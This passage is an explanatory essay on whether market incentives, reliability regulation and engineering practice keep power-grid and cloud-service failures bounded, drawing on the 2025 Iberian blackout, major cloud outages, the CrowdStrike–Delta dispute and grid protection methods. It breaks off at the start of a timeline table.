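# The case that incentives and engineering practice keep infrastructure failures bounded

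## What a bounded failure is, and the argument in outline

Most other work depends on infrastructure such as power grids, communication networks and cloud computing services, all of which fail from time to time. Some engineers, regulators and commentators hold that money, law and engineering practice, more than luck, keep these failures limited. The claim now matters more in practice because the firms and public bodies that run infrastructure have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) for work that people and older automatic equipment have done until now.

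### Area, duration and sectors

A *bounded failure* is one that stays limited in area, duration and the number of sectors it affects, and from which engineers can restore the system. One example is the blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal, which cut off electricity to more than 50 million people, according to POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an analysis of the official investigation. Portugal went without power for up to 12 hours and some regions of Spain for as long as 16. The blackout also disrupted rail services, traffic signals and telecommunications across much of the peninsula. Outside the peninsula, only a small area of southern France lost power, very briefly, and the rest of the European system experienced no disturbance, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the association of Europe's high-voltage grid operators.

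A failure confined to one area can also end sooner. Engineers restored the Iberian supply partly with electricity from France and Morocco, according to *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain*, a notice from ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators. France could not have provided that help if it had lost power too.

A failure can also be large on one dimension and small on another. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a November 2026 outage of Microsoft 365, the company's package of email and office software, hit 74 countries but lasted only about a day. A month earlier, an underground cable fault had cut the main power feed to a single Google data centre in London. The disruption lasted about six hours and reached banks, courts and hospitals, according to *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026).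 The London case fits a definition in Fraunhofer's *Cascading Failure*, a collection of official definitions: a disruption in one infrastructure causes a component of a second to fail, which then disrupts the second.

In *Cascading Trees*, Bernabeu, Chen and Thomas (2017) study cascades in power grids. They are engineers at PJM, which operates a large grid in the eastern United States, and at the utility Dominion Virginia Power. A *cascade* is a sequence in which one component's failure overloads or disturbs others until they fail too. The engineers call a cascade bounded if it stays within a certain area, and "blown-up" if nobody can determine how far it will go. The grid operator of the Canadian province of Alberta sets the area in advance. Its definition of cascading, which Fraunhofer reproduces, covers only losses that nobody can keep from spreading "beyond an area predetermined by studies".

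It is better to set the limit beforehand. Every blackout so far has stopped spreading and eventually ended, so anyone who sets the limit afterwards can call all of them bounded, which makes the claim true by definition.

Bounded failures can be common, as they are in cloud services. Haranas's list for 2026 includes a six-hour failure at the network company Cloudflare in February and the London outage in October, both of which engineers repaired the same day. A system can also run for decades without serious trouble and then have a failure that nothing stops from spreading. A clean record is evidence of how often a system fails, but it is little help in predicting the size of the next failure. For this reason, Bernabeu and colleagues distinguish how often failures happen from how large they are. They write that large cascades are rare on the grid that serves eastern North America, and that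 its engineers have mostly experienced bounded ones. In their view, a resilient grid may well suffer cascades, as long as each one stays within an acceptable region.

In their simulations, the same initial fault could end either way. In one case, a key transmission line disconnected partway through the sequence, and part of the grid went dark while the rest stayed healthy. In the other, the line stayed connected and caused the whole system to collapse. Some failures that look contained by design may have been contained by the order in which things happened to break.

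### How a grid stays in balance

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so generation has to match consumption at every moment. Engineers monitor this balance through the *frequency*, the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second. It is 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. In a conventional power station, the frequency depends on how fast the generator spins. A two-pole generator produces one cycle per turn, so 3,000 turns a minute give 50 Hz and 3,600 give 60 Hz, as Watt-Logic's *The need for stable electricity system frequency* explains. When consumers draw more power than the stations supply, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning rotors, so they slow down and the frequency falls. When supply exceeds demand, the rotors speed up and the frequency rises.

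Britain's system operator, NESO, has to keep the frequency within 0.5 Hz of 50 Hz and aims to keep it within 0.2 Hz in normal conditions, according to its *What is frequency?*. Much of the correction is automatic. The US Department of Energy describes automatic generation control, which continually adjusts the output of power stations, and NESO pays for a service that responds to a sudden change within half a second.

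People respond more slowly, from a control room, where a *control-room operator* monitors the system in real time and can intervene in it. NESO's *What does the Electricity National Control Centre do?* describes the job in Britain. Staff forecast demand from the weather, past years and the television schedule, then instruct power stations to produce more or less as conditions differ from the forecast. They also hold a reserve equal to the largest single source feeding the grid at the time, so the grid should survive the loss of any one power station or import cable, but it may not survive two large losses at once. Staff have to estimate the output of small generators on local networks, such as solar installations, because these do not appear on their screens.

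### Cloud providers and configuration changes

A *cloud provider* is a company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google that rents out computing power, storage and software from its own data centres. Its customers no longer run their own machines, so when the provider's service fails, theirs do too. On 12 June 2025 Google's cloud service broke down, and GitLab, which runs a website where programmers store and share code, had outages for 2 hours and 56 minutes, according to its *Incident Review*.

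The cause was a *configuration change*, which is a change to the settings a program reads rather than to the program itself. Google had added a new policy, with some fields left blank by mistake, to a database that its software checks before serving a request. The database copied the policy around the world within seconds. The checking software could not handle the blank fields, so it crashed, restarted and crashed again in every region. According to Google's incident report, quoted in Willison (2025), the company had released the code region by region. The gradual release did not reveal the fault, because the faulty part of the code ran only once a policy of this kind arrived.

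Changes to live systems have long been the main hazard in this industry. Google's engineers attributed roughly 70% of outages to them in their 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering*, according to Ilmo's *My notes on the SRE book*.

### How a cascade proceeds

Suppose three identical power lines bring 240 megawatts (MW) into a city with no power station of its own. Each line carries 80 MW and can safely carry 100. A storm knocks one down. The other two now carry 120 MW each, so they heat up and sag, and after 15 minutes one of them touches a tree and disconnects. The full 240 MW then shifts to the last line, which disconnects within seconds.

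Control-room operators had fifteen minutes to prevent this by cutting off customers using 40 MW, a measure called *load shedding*. That would have brought each surviving line back to 100 MW and kept five-sixths of the city supplied. Planners could have prevented it earlier by following the *N-1 rule*, which requires a grid to keep working after the loss of any single major component. Here, that would have meant importing no more than 200 MW.

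Servers can fail in the same pattern. The Microsoft outage of 2026 began in gateway servers, which receive users' requests. Microsoft (2026) traced it to a hidden defect that made these servers stop responding under heavy load. Three ordinary conditions then coincided: part of the capacity was out of service, traffic from the company's Teams application had shifted onto the gateways, and North American use was at its daily peak. As servers froze, the system automatically redirected their users to healthy ones, a standard protection that in this case spread the failure by making those servers freeze too. More than 80% of the gateway servers were unresponsive in under two hours, and the failure spread between regions even though their equipment was separated, according to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026).

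Besides overload, a failure can spread through voltage, which is roughly the electrical pressure in the lines. In Spain, power plants disconnected because voltage had risen too high. Those plants had been helping to hold it down, so each disconnection raised it further and caused more plants to disconnect. POWER Magazine puts the loss at more than 2.5 gigawatts (GW) of generation in about 78 seconds. Load shedding started automatically, as designed, but it could not stop the collapse because its designers had prepared for a shortage of generation and a falling frequency.

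### The argument and the evidence it needs

The case for expecting failures to stay bounded has five premises:

1. Operating companies lose by outages, so they have reason to prevent them and to end them quickly.
2. Regulators require redundancy, meaning spare capacity and duplicate equipment.
3. Engineers build systems to isolate faults, to carry on with reduced function when a part fails (*graceful degradation*), and to recover.
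4. Major incidents lead to *hardening*: changes to equipment, rules or practice that prevent or limit a repeat.
5. These conditions will persist as operating companies adopt AI.

Therefore infrastructure failures will stay bounded.

Cost figures are relevant to the first premise if they show who pays. Haranas reports that in a 2026 survey by the Uptime Institute, a research firm, 57% of operators put the cost of their latest major outage above $100,000. That gives operators a reason to care about outages, but the sum is small compared with customers' losses, which Microsoft's resellers put in the millions of dollars for the November failure alone, and a company has less reason to prevent losses that fall on others.

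The evidence for the second premise comes from legal texts and compliance records. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees mandatory standards for users, owners and operators of the high-voltage grid (FERC's *Reliability Primer*, 2020). Such rules are less effective where companies ignore them. The Iberian investigators found that many power plants had protection settings that differed from the requirements or did not suit the system's needs.

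FERC's *Reliability Explainer* states the third premise almost word for word as a requirement that the grid isolate the problem and keep functioning when something fails. Logs of real failures are stronger evidence than designs and tests because they record what happened, not just what engineers intended. That evidence is mixed. Microsoft's regional gaps did not contain its outage, but the French grid kept running after its lines to Spain disconnected within seconds of the Iberian collapse.

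Hardening takes years to judge, because recommendations don't show that anything has changed. According to ENTSO-E (2026), the panel that investigated the Iberian blackout addressed every cause it had identified, with remedies that are "already technologically deployable". But the recommendations are voluntary, and the panel has no mandate to monitor them. POWER Magazine also notes that the causes closely resembled those of a 2024 incident in south-east Europe, after which investigators had also issued recommendations. The fourth premise would be supported by evidence that companies made the changes and that the same kind of failure did not return.

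The fifth premise has the thinnest evidence because it concerns the future. It rests on early deployments and on reasoning about what each protection depends on. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) describes US Energy Department funding for AI tools to manage grid operations and support control-room operators in real time. Auditors in New York who examined utilities' use of AI have already warned of a "growing dependency", according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

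Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion also depends on the assumption that protections built after past failures will contain new kinds of failure. The Iberian blackout tested this assumption because it was Europe's first blackout from excess voltage. The defence plans failed, but the blackout still stopped at the French border.

### Three views

On the *bounded view*, the premises hold and infrastructure failures will remain limited and recoverable. On the *inherent view*, complex interconnected systems occasionally produce very large failures despite every precaution, and the statistics of past blackouts support this. On the *conditional view*, the protections work, but only while people remain in the control room and change remains slow, so adopting AI could weaken them.

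An incident at PJM in early 2016 shows why some people hold the conditional view. Four components failed together, and the loss of one more would have loaded some lines to over 150% of their emergency rating. Control-room operators changed the output of eight generators and rearranged the connections at one point in the network. Bernabeu and colleagues later modelled the episode and estimated that the intervention reduced the probability of a cascade from 49.2%, with 2.7 GW of demand at risk, to zero. The exact figures deserve some caution because the model's probabilities come from equipment owners' judgement rather than counted failures.

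Bernabeu and colleagues also cite an estimate that half of all blackouts develop slowly enough for people to intervene. The Iberian collapse was too fast for that. Spain's operators had equipment that could have lowered the voltage, but they had to switch it on by hand and ran out of time. The investigators recommended automating the switching.

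## Who pays for outages, and what regulators require

The first premise, that companies lose from outages, is strongest where a company depends on its own system. A ransomware attack in 2025 stopped online sales at the British retailer Marks & Spencer for 46 days and cost it an estimated £300 million in sales, according to Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis 2026* (2026). An *operating company*, the firm or public body that runs an infrastructure system, usually bears a smaller share of the total loss, because most of the people who depend on the system are its customers or its customers' customers.

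### What the operating company loses

Operators can lose money from outages in several ways. A power plant that breaks down during a shortage misses the highest prices of the year. In Texas the wholesale price can then reach $5,000 per megawatt-hour, and a plant that has sold its output in advance has to buy the missing power at that price. Britain's local electricity network companies earn a bonus or pay a penalty depending on how many customers lose supply and for how long. Cloud providers owe customers *service credits*, partial refunds for missing a promised level of availability. Uptime Institute reports that Barclays paid millions of pounds in compensation after a software fault in early 2025 made more than half of its transactions fail.

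Customers can also sue or leave, and politicians can intervene. After the Texas blackouts of February 2021, the board of ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, dismissed its chief executive, and all three members of the state utility commission resigned.

Regulated electric utilities have a further reason to invest. In most of the United States, a utility recovers the cost of approved equipment through customers' bills and earns a return on it, so buying a spare transformer can add to its profit.

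The widely circulated figures for what outages cost companies are less reliable than they seem. In a 2025 Uptime Institute survey, 57% of the 94 respondents to the question put the cost of their latest major outage above $100,000, with 37% choosing a range of $100,000 to $1 million and 20% choosing more than $1 million. The combined share a year earlier was 54% of 91 answers, and with samples this small the rise could be due to chance. The answers were also estimates, and Uptime asked respondents to include lost opportunities and damage to reputation.

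Splunk, which sells monitoring software, gives a much larger number. *Beyond the $600 Billion Cost of Downtime* (2026) estimates, from a survey of 2,000 executives, that downtime costs the world's 2,000 largest companies $600 billion a year, or an average of $300 million each. Splunk also puts the cost at over $900,000 an hour. If that means an hour of downtime, the average company would be down for about 330 hours a year, so the total probably includes many events that nobody outside the company would call an outage.

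### What everyone else loses

Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, estimated that major outages cost US electricity customers an average of $67 billion a year between 2018 and 2024, and $121 billion in 2024 alone (*Analysis shows power outages cost US electricity customers billions*). For businesses, they added lost production to the direct costs of the interruption and subtracted the energy saved. For households, they used what people would pay to avoid an outage.

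An outage counted as major if it affected 30,000 customers or 15% of a county's customers, whichever was less. The number of major outages per year rose from 4,666 to 6,533 over the period, and their average length rose from 9.6 to 11.8 hours. Storms, fires and heat explain much but not all of the cost. Most of these outages were bounded, so bounded failures can still be expensive.

Economists call the loss per unit of undelivered electricity the *value of lost load*. Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024) uses a customer survey to estimate it at $35,685 per MWh for a one-hour outage across the Texas system. The state's regulator adopted the figure that August, as Utility Dive reported.

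Suppose an hour-long outage leaves 10,000 MWh undelivered. At the Texas value, customers lose about $357 million. A seller that is paid $100 per MWh loses $1 million in sales but less in profit, because it also spends less on fuel.

The Texas value may be too high. Sergici notes in *Value of Lost Load (VOLL) Study for the ERCOT Region*, a presentation of the results, that the estimates for small businesses are at the high end of the literature. These customers reported moderate losses per outage, but they use so little electricity that their loss per MWh is very large. At $20,000 per MWh, the customers in the example would lose $200 million, and even at a tenth of the Texas value they would lose 36 times as much as the seller.

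The gap affects what a company will spend on prevention. Suppose the outage has a 10% chance of happening in any year, and spending $5 million a year would prevent it. That spending is well worth it overall, because it saves customers an expected $35.7 million a year. But it saves the seller only an expected $100,000 a year, so a seller that considers only its own finances won't spend the money unless each such outage also brings a penalty of at least $49 million.

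A regulator can close this gap without imposing a penalty by ordering the precaution, or by approving it and letting the company charge customers for it. Texas adopted its value of lost load partly for this purpose. Planners can use it to value a project that prevents 1,000 MWh of lost supply a year at up to $35.7 million a year to customers, even though the company's sales would barely change.

### How grid reliability law works

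In North America, most of the rules come from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit body. Committees made up largely of industry members draft each standard, and the industry votes on it. In the United States, the standard then goes to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which can approve it or send it back. FERC can order NERC to address a subject but cannot write the standard itself. Canadian provinces adopt the standards under their own laws.

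In 2005 Congress added section 215 to the Federal Power Act to provide for mandatory standards. FERC approved the first ones, and they became enforceable in June 2007. The standards make the N-1 rule law by requiring companies to plan for the loss of major components. They also require companies to keep trees away from high-voltage lines and employ certified control-room operators. They do not cover the local lines along streets, where most interruptions start and which state commissions regulate.

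Six regional bodies audit companies on NERC's behalf and propose penalties, which FERC can review. The law allows penalties of more than $1.5 million per violation per day. Regulators can penalize a company before anything fails, because the penalty is for breaking a rule. In 2019 NERC fined one utility $10 million for 127 breaches of its security standards, none of which had caused a blackout. These early penalties are the best argument for the second premise, that regulators require redundancy. Large blackouts are too rare for a company to learn much from them about its own habits, but an auditor can find an untrimmed tree or a wrong setting in any year.

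The same feature means that a company that blacks out a city without breaking a standard owes no penalty under this system. Penalties after real blackouts have also been modest. In 2009, Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout, about half of what the seller in the example would have to expect before it bought the precaution.

Private lawsuits add little. American utilities' terms of service commonly exclude compensation for outages unless the utility was grossly negligent. In 2023, the Texas Supreme Court ruled that ERCOT has sovereign immunity, which normally protects governments from lawsuits.

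In the European Union, the Commission adopts the grid rules as binding regulations. A 2017 regulation on system operation contains the N-1 rule, and a companion regulation requires each national grid operator to prepare plans for defending and restoring its system. National regulators enforce these rules, and EU law requires that each regulator have the power to fine a transmission company up to 10% of its yearly turnover or to ask a court to do so. For a large company, this can far exceed an American penalty, but a high maximum fine deters only companies that expect an inspection. Many Iberian power plants had the wrong protection settings until the blackout of April 2025 exposed them.

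### Newer rules for banks and cloud providers

Cloud computing had no equivalent of these standards for most of its history. The EU has gone furthest in creating one. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to test their systems, report serious incidents and plan how they would leave a technology supplier. It also lets European financial supervisors inspect the suppliers they designate as critical. Their first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, included Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses. A supplier that refuses to cooperate with an inspection faces daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months.

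A second EU law, the NIS2 directive, covers cloud providers and data centres along with energy and transport. It requires them to manage risks to their systems and report significant incidents. The maximum fine is at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Britain has given its financial regulators similar powers over suppliers that the Treasury designates.

These laws regulate preparation and reporting. A customer who loses money in an outage normally still has to rely on the contract with the provider for compensation. Suppose a company pays $20,000 a month for office software for 500 employees, under a contract that refunds half the monthly fee if availability falls below 99%. A 24-hour outage in a 30-day month reduces availability to 96.7%, so the company gets $10,000 back. If the outage stopped all 500 employees from working, and each employee costs the company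 $400 a day, the company lost $200,000.

### Delta against CrowdStrike

The best-documented test of such contracts began on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights. It says the outage cost it $550 million in lost revenue and extra expenses but saved it $50 million on fuel, according to the Australian news site 2LT.

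CrowdStrike's lawyer replied that the company's liability should be less than $10 million, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune, *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024). Cybersecurity specialist Ilia Kolochenko told the trade magazine Security Management that most security companies' contracts similarly exclude or cap this kind of damage, so a customer can win in court and still spend more on lawyers than it recovers.

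Delta sued CrowdStrike in October 2024. In May 2025 a Georgia judge dismissed some of Delta's claims but let it try to prove that CrowdStrike had been grossly negligent, according to KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*. The ruling matters because courts often refuse to apply a liability cap to gross negligence. CrowdStrike has also sued Delta. It blames the airline's slow recovery on antiquated computer systems, and if that is right, Delta could have prevented some of the $500 million loss. CrowdStrike (2026) told investors in a quarterly filing that the two sides were still exchanging evidence in mid-2026.

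Passengers have done worse in court than Delta. They had no contract with CrowdStrike, so no cap applied to them. But a federal court dismissed their case in June 2025, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in May 2026. CrowdStrike explained after the first ruling that the federal law deregulating airlines overrides state-law claims related to airline services, even when the defendant is not an airline.

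CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in its annual report, lists expenses from the incident, after insurance, of $60.1 million in one financial year and $117.7 million in the next. Over the following six months, a recovery of $14.5 million in one quarter nearly cancelled the expenses of the other, bringing the total by July 2026 to about $181 million, a little over a third of what Delta alone says it lost. The total excludes the concessions that CrowdStrike gave customers to keep them, and it could still rise if the company loses to Delta in court. CrowdStrike describes the settlements it has offered to customers as immaterial, and insurance covers all of them.

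CrowdStrike's customers did not leave in large numbers either. In August 2026 the company reported that its recurring revenue had grown 25% in a year, to $5.84 billion, and that it was keeping a larger share of its existing business than before.

### Do markets reward fragile systems?

Within a week of the failure, the computer scientist Barath Raghavan and the security technologist Bruce Schneier had predicted much of this. In *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness* (2024), they argue that markets reward companies for building systems that work cheaply in normal conditions and fail badly. Spare capacity costs money every quarter, while a large failure may never happen. If one does, others bear most of the cost. Share prices recover, fines are small, lawsuits settle and insurance pays.

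As an example, they write that CrowdStrike could have avoided a major failure by sending the update to 1% of its users, then 10%, then everyone, a practice engineers call a *staged rollout*. Staging takes engineers' time and can delay a complex release by months, so they think an executive who considers only the market incentives will correctly decide to risk skipping it.

Customers make the same calculation, because backup systems reduce their short-term profits too. Raghavan and Schneier add that outsourcing conceals the risk. A company can easily compare a supplier's price with the cost of doing the work itself, but it has trouble finding out which suppliers that supplier depends on, or how many of its competitors depend on the same one.

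CrowdStrike's later accounts support most of this argument. The outcome of the lawsuits was even milder than predicted, because courts dismissed the passengers' and shareholders' cases without a settlement. The point about fines remains open, because the US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission have asked the company for information about the incident.

One reply is that some outages are worth tolerating. A customer who accepts a liability cap presumably pays a lower price, and one who needs more protection can hire a second supplier or keep a backup. Competition should then produce about as much resilience as customers want to pay for. This reasoning works for a bank that understands its contract, but not for airline passengers or hospital patients, who never agreed to the cap and had no say in the price.

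According to Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (2026), fewer operators report having had an outage with a significant impact in the past three years, which continues a long trend. Uptime's outage analysis found that cloud and internet companies had a below-average share of publicly reported outages in 2025, which Uptime attributed to their investment in spreading work across many sites. These companies would not have made that investment if resilience were simply a competitive disadvantage.

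These shares are weak evidence, however. Uptime collects the cases largely from news reports, and telecommunications outages rose sharply in 2025, which would reduce every other sector's share even if its own outages stayed the same. The decline in operators reporting outages is better evidence, but it measures how often outages happen, not how serious they are. One outage in ten is still serious or severe, and the share of public outages lasting more than 48 hours has risen for two years in a row.

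This is roughly what one would expect if companies have a real but partial incentive to prevent failures. A company pays for frequent small failures itself, in refunds and repairs, so it has reason to prevent them. In a very large failure, other parties' losses grow much faster than the company's own. Operators' risk assessments fit this pattern. In Uptime Institute's 2026 survey, 83% of operators said their assessments covered the running of their data centres, but only 39% said they covered systemic risk from other companies.

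Raghavan and Schneier include electricity among their brittle systems, but their argument applies less well there. A regulated utility can earn a return on redundancy, and the N-1 rule requires it to have some. Raghavan and Schneier also propose regulation for software. They doubt that a fixed list of tests could cover constantly changing systems, so they want the law to require a process in which companies deliberately break parts of their systems and repair what they find. Netflix already does this voluntarily with a tool called Chaos Monkey. On their account, then, the first premise cannot support the case for bounded failure without the second.

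### Cuba in 2026

Both premises assume that a company has the means to prevent a failure when it wants to or when the law requires it to. Cuba's grid collapsed on 18 September 2026, leaving millions of people without electricity. CBS News' *Cuba's power grid collapses again, leaving millions without electricity* (2026) counts this as at least the sixth collapse since US President Donald Trump cut off fuel to the island in January. *Cuba hit with seventh major blackout of the year* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report in the Jamaica Observer, gives seven.

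Cuba's government had strong political reasons to prevent the blackouts, so a lack of incentive did not cause them. Xinhua's *Cuba suffers another nationwide blackout* (2026) reports that the country's equipment was ageing and that it had received only one major shipment of crude oil since January, about 100,000 tonnes from Russia. The nationwide blackouts had begun in October 2024, before the fuel cut-off, so the fuel shortage explains only part of the problem.

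*Cuba Faces Yet Another Total Blackout from National Electrical System* (Vasquez, 2026) reports that on the day of the September collapse, Cuba's grid had 1,113 MW of generation available for an expected demand of 3,210 MW. A grid that can supply only about a third of demand has no reserve to replace a power station that fails, and its staff have to disconnect customers on ordinary days as well as in emergencies. Cuba also has no cables to its neighbours, so it cannot restart with their help in the way Spain and Portugal did.

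Even so, not every failure spread across the whole island. On 25 October a disconnected power line cut off only two eastern provinces, Santiago de Cuba and Guantánamo, while the country was more than 1,700 MW short of power, according to The Rio Times' *Cuba Grid Fails Again in 2 Eastern Provinces* (2026). At least six island-wide failures had come before it. The case for bounded failure therefore applies only where operating companies can buy fuel and spare parts, and where regulators can enforce their rules.

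## How power grids stop a failure from spreading

A grid with enough fuel and spare equipment, which Cuba's grid lacked, has several ways to stop a failure from spreading. Planners prepare for failures, automatic equipment reacts within seconds, control-room operators follow within minutes, and if these measures fail, engineers restart the grid over several hours. The Iberian blackout of April 2025 tested nearly all of these protections in one afternoon. Most failed, and a panel of 49 European experts spent ten months working out why.

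### Planning for the loss of one component

Grid staff apply the N-1 rule before anything has failed. Control-room software simulates the loss of each major line, transformer and power station in turn, using the present state of the grid, and warns staff if any loss would overload something else. Such software typically runs every 5 or 10 minutes, according to EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), a technical note from an American research institute. Staff then change the output of power stations or switch lines until the warning clears. After a real loss, they must do this again.

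The rule covers single losses because there are too many combinations of losses to guard against them all. A grid with 1,000 major components has 1,000 possible single losses but almost 500,000 possible pairs. Ignoring most pairs is reasonable if failures are independent. Suppose each of two power stations has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day. Both will fail on the same day about once in a million days if the failures are independent, but once in 1,000 days if the only cause is a wrong setting that both stations share. When several supposedly independent components fail for one shared reason, engineers call it a *common-cause failure*.

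### Relays

When lightning strikes a line or a tree touches it, a large current flows through the fault. A *relay*, a device that measures current and voltage at one point, detects the fault and opens the circuit breakers at the ends of the line, usually within about a tenth of a second. The electricity shifts to other lines, which should have enough spare capacity to carry it if planners have followed the N-1 rule. If a breaker sticks, slower backup relays disconnect a larger area.

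Relays also disconnect power stations when the voltage or frequency could damage them. Each relay is set to protect its own equipment, even if the rest of the grid needs that equipment running, so a brief disturbance can disconnect many healthy plants at once. Grid rules therefore require *ride-through*, the ability to stay connected during such a disturbance. Large users need it too, because a sudden loss of demand also upsets the balance between supply and demand, as happened when data centres in Virginia disconnected together in 2024.

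### Frequency response and the time available

When a power station disconnects, the frequency initially falls at the rate

df/dt = f0 × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

where:

- df/dt is the fall in frequency per second, in Hz per second;
- f0 is the normal frequency, 50 or 60 Hz;
- ΔP is the generation lost, in GW;
- H is the *inertia constant*, the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the rotors could replace the generators' full output;
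- S is the total capacity of the generators running, in GW.

The factor of 2 appears because a rotor's kinetic energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so a 1% fall in speed releases about 2% of that energy.

If an isolated 50 Hz system of 25 GW with an inertia constant of 3 seconds loses 2 GW of generation, its frequency falls at 50 × 2 / (2 × 3 × 25), or about 0.67 Hz per second, and reaches 49 Hz in about 1.5 seconds. No person can understand an alarm and act on it in that time. Solar panels and most wind turbines connect through power electronics and normally add no inertia, so a grid that relies on them has even less time. With an inertia constant of 1.5 seconds, the same system would reach 49 Hz in 0.75 seconds.

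Automatic frequency response slows the fall and then stops it. Power stations and batteries measure the frequency and raise their output when it drops, without waiting for an instruction. The grid operators of continental Europe jointly hold 3 GW of this reserve, roughly the output of two very large nuclear units, and all of it has to be available within 30 seconds. It cannot make up for a loss larger than 3 GW. A response time of 30 seconds would be far too slow for the isolated system, but on a 300 GW grid with the same inertia constant, a 2 GW loss lowers the frequency by only 0.056 Hz per second, so it would take 18 seconds to reach 49 Hz even with no response. This is a strong reason to connect national grids.

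### Load shedding

If the frequency keeps falling, relays start to disconnect customers. In continental Europe they have to start at 49 Hz, and they should have cut off about 45% of demand in stages by 48 Hz. Suppose the isolated system sheds 5% of its demand, or 1.25 GW, at 49 Hz. The shortfall drops to 0.75 GW, and the frequency falls at 0.25 Hz per second. It reaches 48.8 Hz after another 0.8 seconds. If a second stage of the same size acts there, generation exceeds demand and the frequency recovers, with a tenth of customers disconnected.

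Britain relied on load shedding in August 2019, when a loss of generation left over a million customers without electricity for nearly an hour (recalled in the UK Energy Research Centre's 2026 commentary *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*). The rest of the country kept its supply.

Automatic load-shedding schemes have become less dependable, though. EPRI reports that over the past five years they have tended to disconnect less load than expected in major events. One reason is that a relay disconnects a whole local circuit, including any rooftop solar panels on it, so cutting off a district that uses 10 MW and generates 6 MW relieves the grid of only 4 MW. Load shedding also cannot lower a voltage that is too high.

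### Islanding

*Islanding* means splitting a grid into separate parts so that a disturbance in one does not bring down the others. All the conventional generators on an alternating-current grid turn in step, or in *synchronism*. If the generators in one region slow too much, they fall out of step, and power surges back and forth through the lines connecting that region to its neighbours. Relays on those lines detect the surges and open the breakers within a fraction of a second.

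A region separated from the rest of the grid has to balance its own supply and demand. If it was importing a fifth of its electricity, it must cut about a fifth of its demand within seconds or collapse. According to EPRI, grid operators have become more reluctant to separate regions because connected regions can share reserves during a disturbance.

### Manual orders and black start

Control-room operators can change exports, switch lines, and order power stations to start or customers to disconnect. In Texas in February 2021, they ordered rolling blackouts to keep the whole grid from collapsing. Libre Mercado's *Segundo apagón industrial en una semana por una caída eólica "no prevista"* (2026) reports that Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, asked industrial users to disconnect twice within a week in July 2026, the second time because of an unforeseen drop in wind power. Such orders take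 effect in minutes at best, and a gas plant that is not already running can need hours to start.

If the whole grid has lost power, the last resort is a *black start*, in which engineers restart it with plants that need no outside electricity. Most power stations need outside electricity to run their pumps, fans and controls, but some hydroelectric plants can start from a battery or a small diesel generator and then supply a line to a larger station. Engineers reconnect customers in small blocks because a sudden rise in demand can easily destabilize a newly restored area. Connecting a 50 MW town to an area that generates 200 MW, for example, immediately raises demand by a quarter of the area's output. Engineers join the restored areas once their frequencies match.

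### Spain before the blackout

Demand in mainland Spain at 12:30 on 28 April 2025 was 25,184 MW, which the responsible minister called low, according to PV Tech's *Spanish Minister rules out cyberattack as reason for April's blackout*. Solar and wind farms supplied most of it. The Portuguese research institute INESC TEC estimates that conventional generators, which have heavy rotors, supplied only about 7 GW, half of it nuclear.

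Spain had enough electricity but had trouble controlling its voltage. Engineers control voltage through *reactive power*, which flows back and forth between equipment on an alternating-current grid without doing any net work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage around it. Lines carrying little electricity produce reactive power, so their voltage tends to rise.

Conventional power stations in Spain had to absorb reactive power whenever the voltage rose. The panel found that several large ones met the required level less than 75% of the time, according to POWER Magazine, and they faced no financial penalty for falling short. Solar and wind farms had to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so they absorbed less when they generated less, regardless of the voltage. Spain also had *shunt reactors*, coils that absorb reactive power, but staff connected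 them by hand.

A conventional unit in Andalusia that was scheduled for 28 April 2025 became unavailable the evening before. Red Eléctrica replaced it overnight but concluded from its security assessments that no replacement was needed during the day, according to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a presentation of the panel's first findings. EPRI calculates that the number of voltage-controlling units scheduled for that day was the lowest of the year.

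Spain's high-voltage grid had little margin between the highest voltage it allowed and the voltage at which power plants could disconnect. The grid runs at a nominal 400 kilovolts (kV). Most of Europe limits such grids to 420 kV, but Spain allowed 435 kV, and its power plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Soon after 10:30, the voltage in part of the grid briefly came close to 435 kV.

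At 12:03 the power and voltage began to swing about 0.6 times a second, and at 12:19 a slower swing started across the whole European grid. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) attributes the first swing to a probable control fault at a solar plant in Badajoz province. Following their agreed procedure, staff in Spain and France reconnected lines and cut Spanish exports to France by a total of 1,300 MW, and the swings died away. But these measures left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. Staff had also disconnected some shunt reactors because the swings had temporarily pulled the voltage down, and by 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected.

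Red Eléctrica also ordered a gas plant in Andalusia to start, to help control the voltage. The plant needed an hour and a half to start and would have been ready at 14:00, almost 90 minutes after Spain lost power.

### The collapse

The times and quantities in the sequence below come from POWER Magazine and from Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, which summarizes the panel's factual report.

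| Time | Event |
|---|---|
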